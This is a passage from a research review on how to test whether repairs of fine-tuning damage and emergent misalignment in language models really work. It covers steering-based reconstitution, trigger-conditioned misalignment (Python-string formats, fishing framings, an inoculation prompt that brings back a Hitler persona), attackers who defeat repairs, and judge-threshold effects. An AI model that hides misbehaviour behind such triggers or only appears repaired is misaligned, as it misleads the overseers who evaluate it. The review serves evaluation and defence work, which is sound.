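However, PatchBench tests chat models as their developers released them, so its results are not direct evidence about fine-tuning damage. To apply the method to a repaired fine-tune, a reviewer would collect harmful requests that the damaged model answers, write neighbours for each, and compare the repaired model with the original on all of them. The method fits only repairs that restore refusal, not repairs of emergent misalignment.

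### Test abilities separately from alignment

A repair that preserves the model's answers to harmless neighbours can still damage its other abilities. With AlphaSteer, Mistral-7B still answered 95.8% of harmless neighbours, down from 99.2%, but its MMLU score fell from 62.0% to 51.7%. A reviewer needs both tests, along with a test of the task that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

None of these should depend on a judge's alignment score, the way Nadaf's measure of the narrow task did. The narrow task also needs more than one metric, because two metrics can give very different estimates of how much of the training a repair has kept, as happened when researchers removed the top directions of a weight update. For general ability, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses three benchmarks that need no judge. It flags any model that loses more than five points while its misalignment rises, because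 some of the apparent misalignment may just be lost competence.

Incoherent text can make a repair look more successful than it is. The usual tests leave out incoherent answers, so a repair can lower the misalignment rate by breaking the model. Nadaf saw this when he steered the original model harder than in the experiments described earlier. The measured misalignment rate fell, but 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Evaluations should therefore report the share of incoherent answers next to every misalignment rate.

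### Check whether the repair removed the fault or suppressed it

A repaired model may behave well and still contain the full mechanism for misbehaviour. Nadaf's reconstitution test checks for this by measuring how hard one has to push the model to bring the misbehaviour back. If a repair has removed the mechanism, bringing it back should take a stronger push than before.

He applied the test to the last of the three weight edits described earlier, which removes the persona directions from the outputs of the matrices that write to the residual stream. He made the edit in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, at layers 18, 24 and 30:

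W ← (I − UUᵀ)W

The columns of U are the persona directions. He then steered the edited and unedited models along the leading persona direction at the same three layers, using doses of 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30 relative to the usual scale of the activations. At each dose he used 75 prompts to measure the preference for misaligned over aligned answers, as a difference in log-probability.

Both models first showed a clear increase in their preference for misaligned answers at a dose of 0.15. The preference rose 1.21 times as steeply in the edited model as in the other (95% interval 1.12 to 1.37), so the edit had not made the behaviour harder to bring back. A random vector never produced this increase. Nadaf also re-extracted the persona directions from the edited model, and about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had cleared.

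The second extraction is the more informative result because it shows that the edited model still produces the direction by itself. Nadaf did no training between the edit and the second extraction, so the direction must come from parts of the model he hadn't edited, such as the other 45 layers. The similar steering dose is not very surprising, because steering adds the direction straight to the residual stream and the edit didn't change how most later layers respond to it.

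The test has some weaknesses as evidence about repair. The model had never been misaligned, and Nadaf compared the probabilities of fixed answers rather than having the model write its own. The doses were also far enough apart to hide a small difference in the starting point. Still, the test needs no training, and anyone with the weights can run it on a repaired model and compare the result with the original's. If the repaired model needs a weaker push than the original, some of the damage is probably still there.

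### Ask again in the style of the training data

Misalignment can also return without steering if a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They studied three interventions that can make a model look aligned on the usual questions: mixing harmless examples into the harmful data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

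In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were normal. The model answered the ordinary questions safely, but not always when the researchers moved the same questions to the sea, for example by changing a boring road trip into a boring fishing trip. In other experiments the training data included insecure code, and the trigger was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The percentages of misaligned answers were:

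| Model and training | Trigger | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Fishing trip (one question) | 0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python string | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Python string | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Python string | near 0 | 0.41 |

Diluting the insecure code had little effect on how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers with the trigger present. That rate was 25.0% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Training on harmless conversations afterwards is closest to a repair, and it seems to remove most of this misalignment. The trigger still raised the rate about tenfold, mostly through two of the eight questions, but only to 0.41%. An ordinary test without the trigger would have missed the remaining misalignment.

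TruthfulQA, a standard benchmark, would also have missed it. The models from the first and last rows scored about as well as the original GPT-4o, whereas Betley and colleagues had found that openly misaligned models score worse.

Inoculation prompting can leave a model with stronger triggers for the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked its name in the format of the 90 answers, the model almost never said Hitler without a system prompt. It nearly always did when the training instruction was the system prompt, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even a system prompt telling it never to adopt unexpected characters often had this effect. Drake and Eberstadt's rate of 0.0% after inoculation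 therefore needs to be tested with similar system prompts before anyone treats inoculation as a cure.

None of these experiments edited directions, so it is unclear how often a projection or ablation leaves a trigger in place. Nadaf's edited model moved towards misaligned answers under a prompt similar to an inoculation prompt, but he tried only one dose.

To look for triggers, a reviewer can repeat the standard questions using the subject, output format and system prompt of the training data. The reviewer should also give the original model the same prompts, to check whether they cause bad answers by themselves. If the training data is unavailable, the average shift in activations on unrelated text may reveal what the data was about.

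### Change the training and repair again

Researchers usually test a repair on damage they produced themselves, with one set of training choices, so the results may not apply to other cases. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, removing the top two directions of the weight update was much less effective after broader or longer training, and an attacker who knew about the repair defeated it completely.

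The same researchers also tested a preventive measure in which the provider freezes some layers' weights during fine-tuning. They chose the layers by copying the original model's activations into the damaged model to find how deep they had to go before refusal returned. In Llama, that meant freezing the first 18 of 32 layers. Refusal stayed near its original level with five or ten harmful examples, but it had collapsed by 25, and with 100 it was close to zero in all six models tested. The fine-tuning had suppressed refusal in another way, by changing the layers that weren't frozen.

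When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, freezing kept Llama's refusal rate at 74 to 92%, but with 15 harmful examples the rate was 8 to 14%. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but testing it only at that level would make it look much stronger than it is.

These limits would matter less if a developer could tell when a repair had failed, but the researchers' warning signal caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs. They had set the signal so that no more than 5% of harmless fine-tunes would trigger it.

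They propose five checks based on these failures: testing the defence against someone who knows about it, reporting the range of conditions in which it works, measuring refusal of harmless requests, comparing with a matched control, and giving the developer an observable sign of failure. These are good requirements for a repair that restores refusal, but a repair for emergent misalignment also needs checks that cover triggers and the trained task.

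### Question the measurement

Even if a repair passes every test, the result depends on the scoring method. When a repair raises an answer's alignment score from 25 to 35, the answer no longer counts as misaligned under the usual threshold of 30, although it may be only slightly better.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compared misalignment before and after a further phase of training in 75 runs, applying different thresholds to the same judge scores. Misalignment fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points with a threshold of 20 and 6.7 with a threshold of 40. At least 96% of the runs showed a reduction at every threshold tried. The finding that misalignment fell is therefore secure, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the threshold.

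The judge may also use few of the scores available to it. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different scores, so his misalignment rate mostly measured how often the judge gave one particular score. Reporting the whole distribution of scores, or the rate at several thresholds, would reveal this. Scoring the same answers with a second judge also helps, because Gupta and colleagues, cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that a different judge can change the rate substantially.

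Whether an intervention to preserve refusal appears to work can depend on the scorer. Freezing layers in OLMo-2-13B while training it on 100 harmful examples reduced the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe from 89–95% to 23–63%, even though the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Across the six models, many more answers were safe but contained no refusal phrase, and two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. Whether this counts as a partial success depends on whether the aim is refusal or harmless answers.

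A low misalignment rate is limited evidence that a repair has worked if it comes from a small set of questions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions with one answer to each, so a single misaligned answer gives a rate of 1.4%. It treats a model as dangerous above 6%, which requires at least five misaligned answers. A repaired model that gives no misaligned answers could still have a true rate as high as about 4% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

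Sampling more answers to the same prompts only improves the estimate of how the model behaves on those prompts. Nadaf's misaligned model gave misaligned answers nearly half the time on some prompts, but gave none on 25 of the 83. The unrepaired model would have passed a test made up of prompts like those 25.

Treating comparisons from the same prompt as independent also makes weak evidence look stronger. When Nadaf blocked a shared subspace of the weights during training, the effect was significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.033) only if he counted all 195 comparisons separately, even though they came from 75 prompts.

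Results can also vary between training runs. When Dubiński and colleagues instructed their inoculated models to be funny when roleplaying, some never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although the models differed only in their random seed. A repair tested on only one fine-tuned model may therefore have succeeded by chance.

The repair data can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The initial results suggested that about 40 examples of good advice were enough to realign the model, and that it then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice.

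Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the model could be misaligned again. They conclude that length largely explained the fast realignment, and that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggests. Nadaf replies that matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment. His reading fits the reported results better, since the model still became misaligned after the lengths were matched. But the experiment shows that a repair can seem permanent because of a superficial feature of the data. A reviewer can test for this by matching the lengths and then trying to misalign the repaired model again.

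In the same study, the misaligned model showed no strong sign of misalignment on a benchmark of harmful requests, so a refusal test can't confirm that a repair has cured emergent misalignment. Earlier work had linked sharp changes in the direction of the LoRA weights during training to the onset of misalignment, but in this study they didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. An internal measure that returns to normal is therefore not enough to show that a model is repaired. All the results come from one model, one judge and eight questions, so they are more useful as a warning about method than as an estimate of how fragile repairs are.

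### A checklist for reviewers

1. Compare the repair with several random controls, matched on the amount removed as well as on rank.
2. Test harmless requests that share the wording or the structure of harmful ones.
3. Measure the trained task and general ability without an alignment judge, and report incoherent answers.
4. Measure how strong a push brings the misbehaviour back, compared with the original model.
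5. Repeat the standard questions in the subject, format and system prompt of the training data.
6. Repair models trained with other data mixtures, more matrices, more passes and new seeds, and include an attacker who knows the repair.
7. Rescore the answers with a second judge and at several thresholds, and treat each prompt as one observation.
8. Match the length of good and bad examples, then try to damage the repaired model again.
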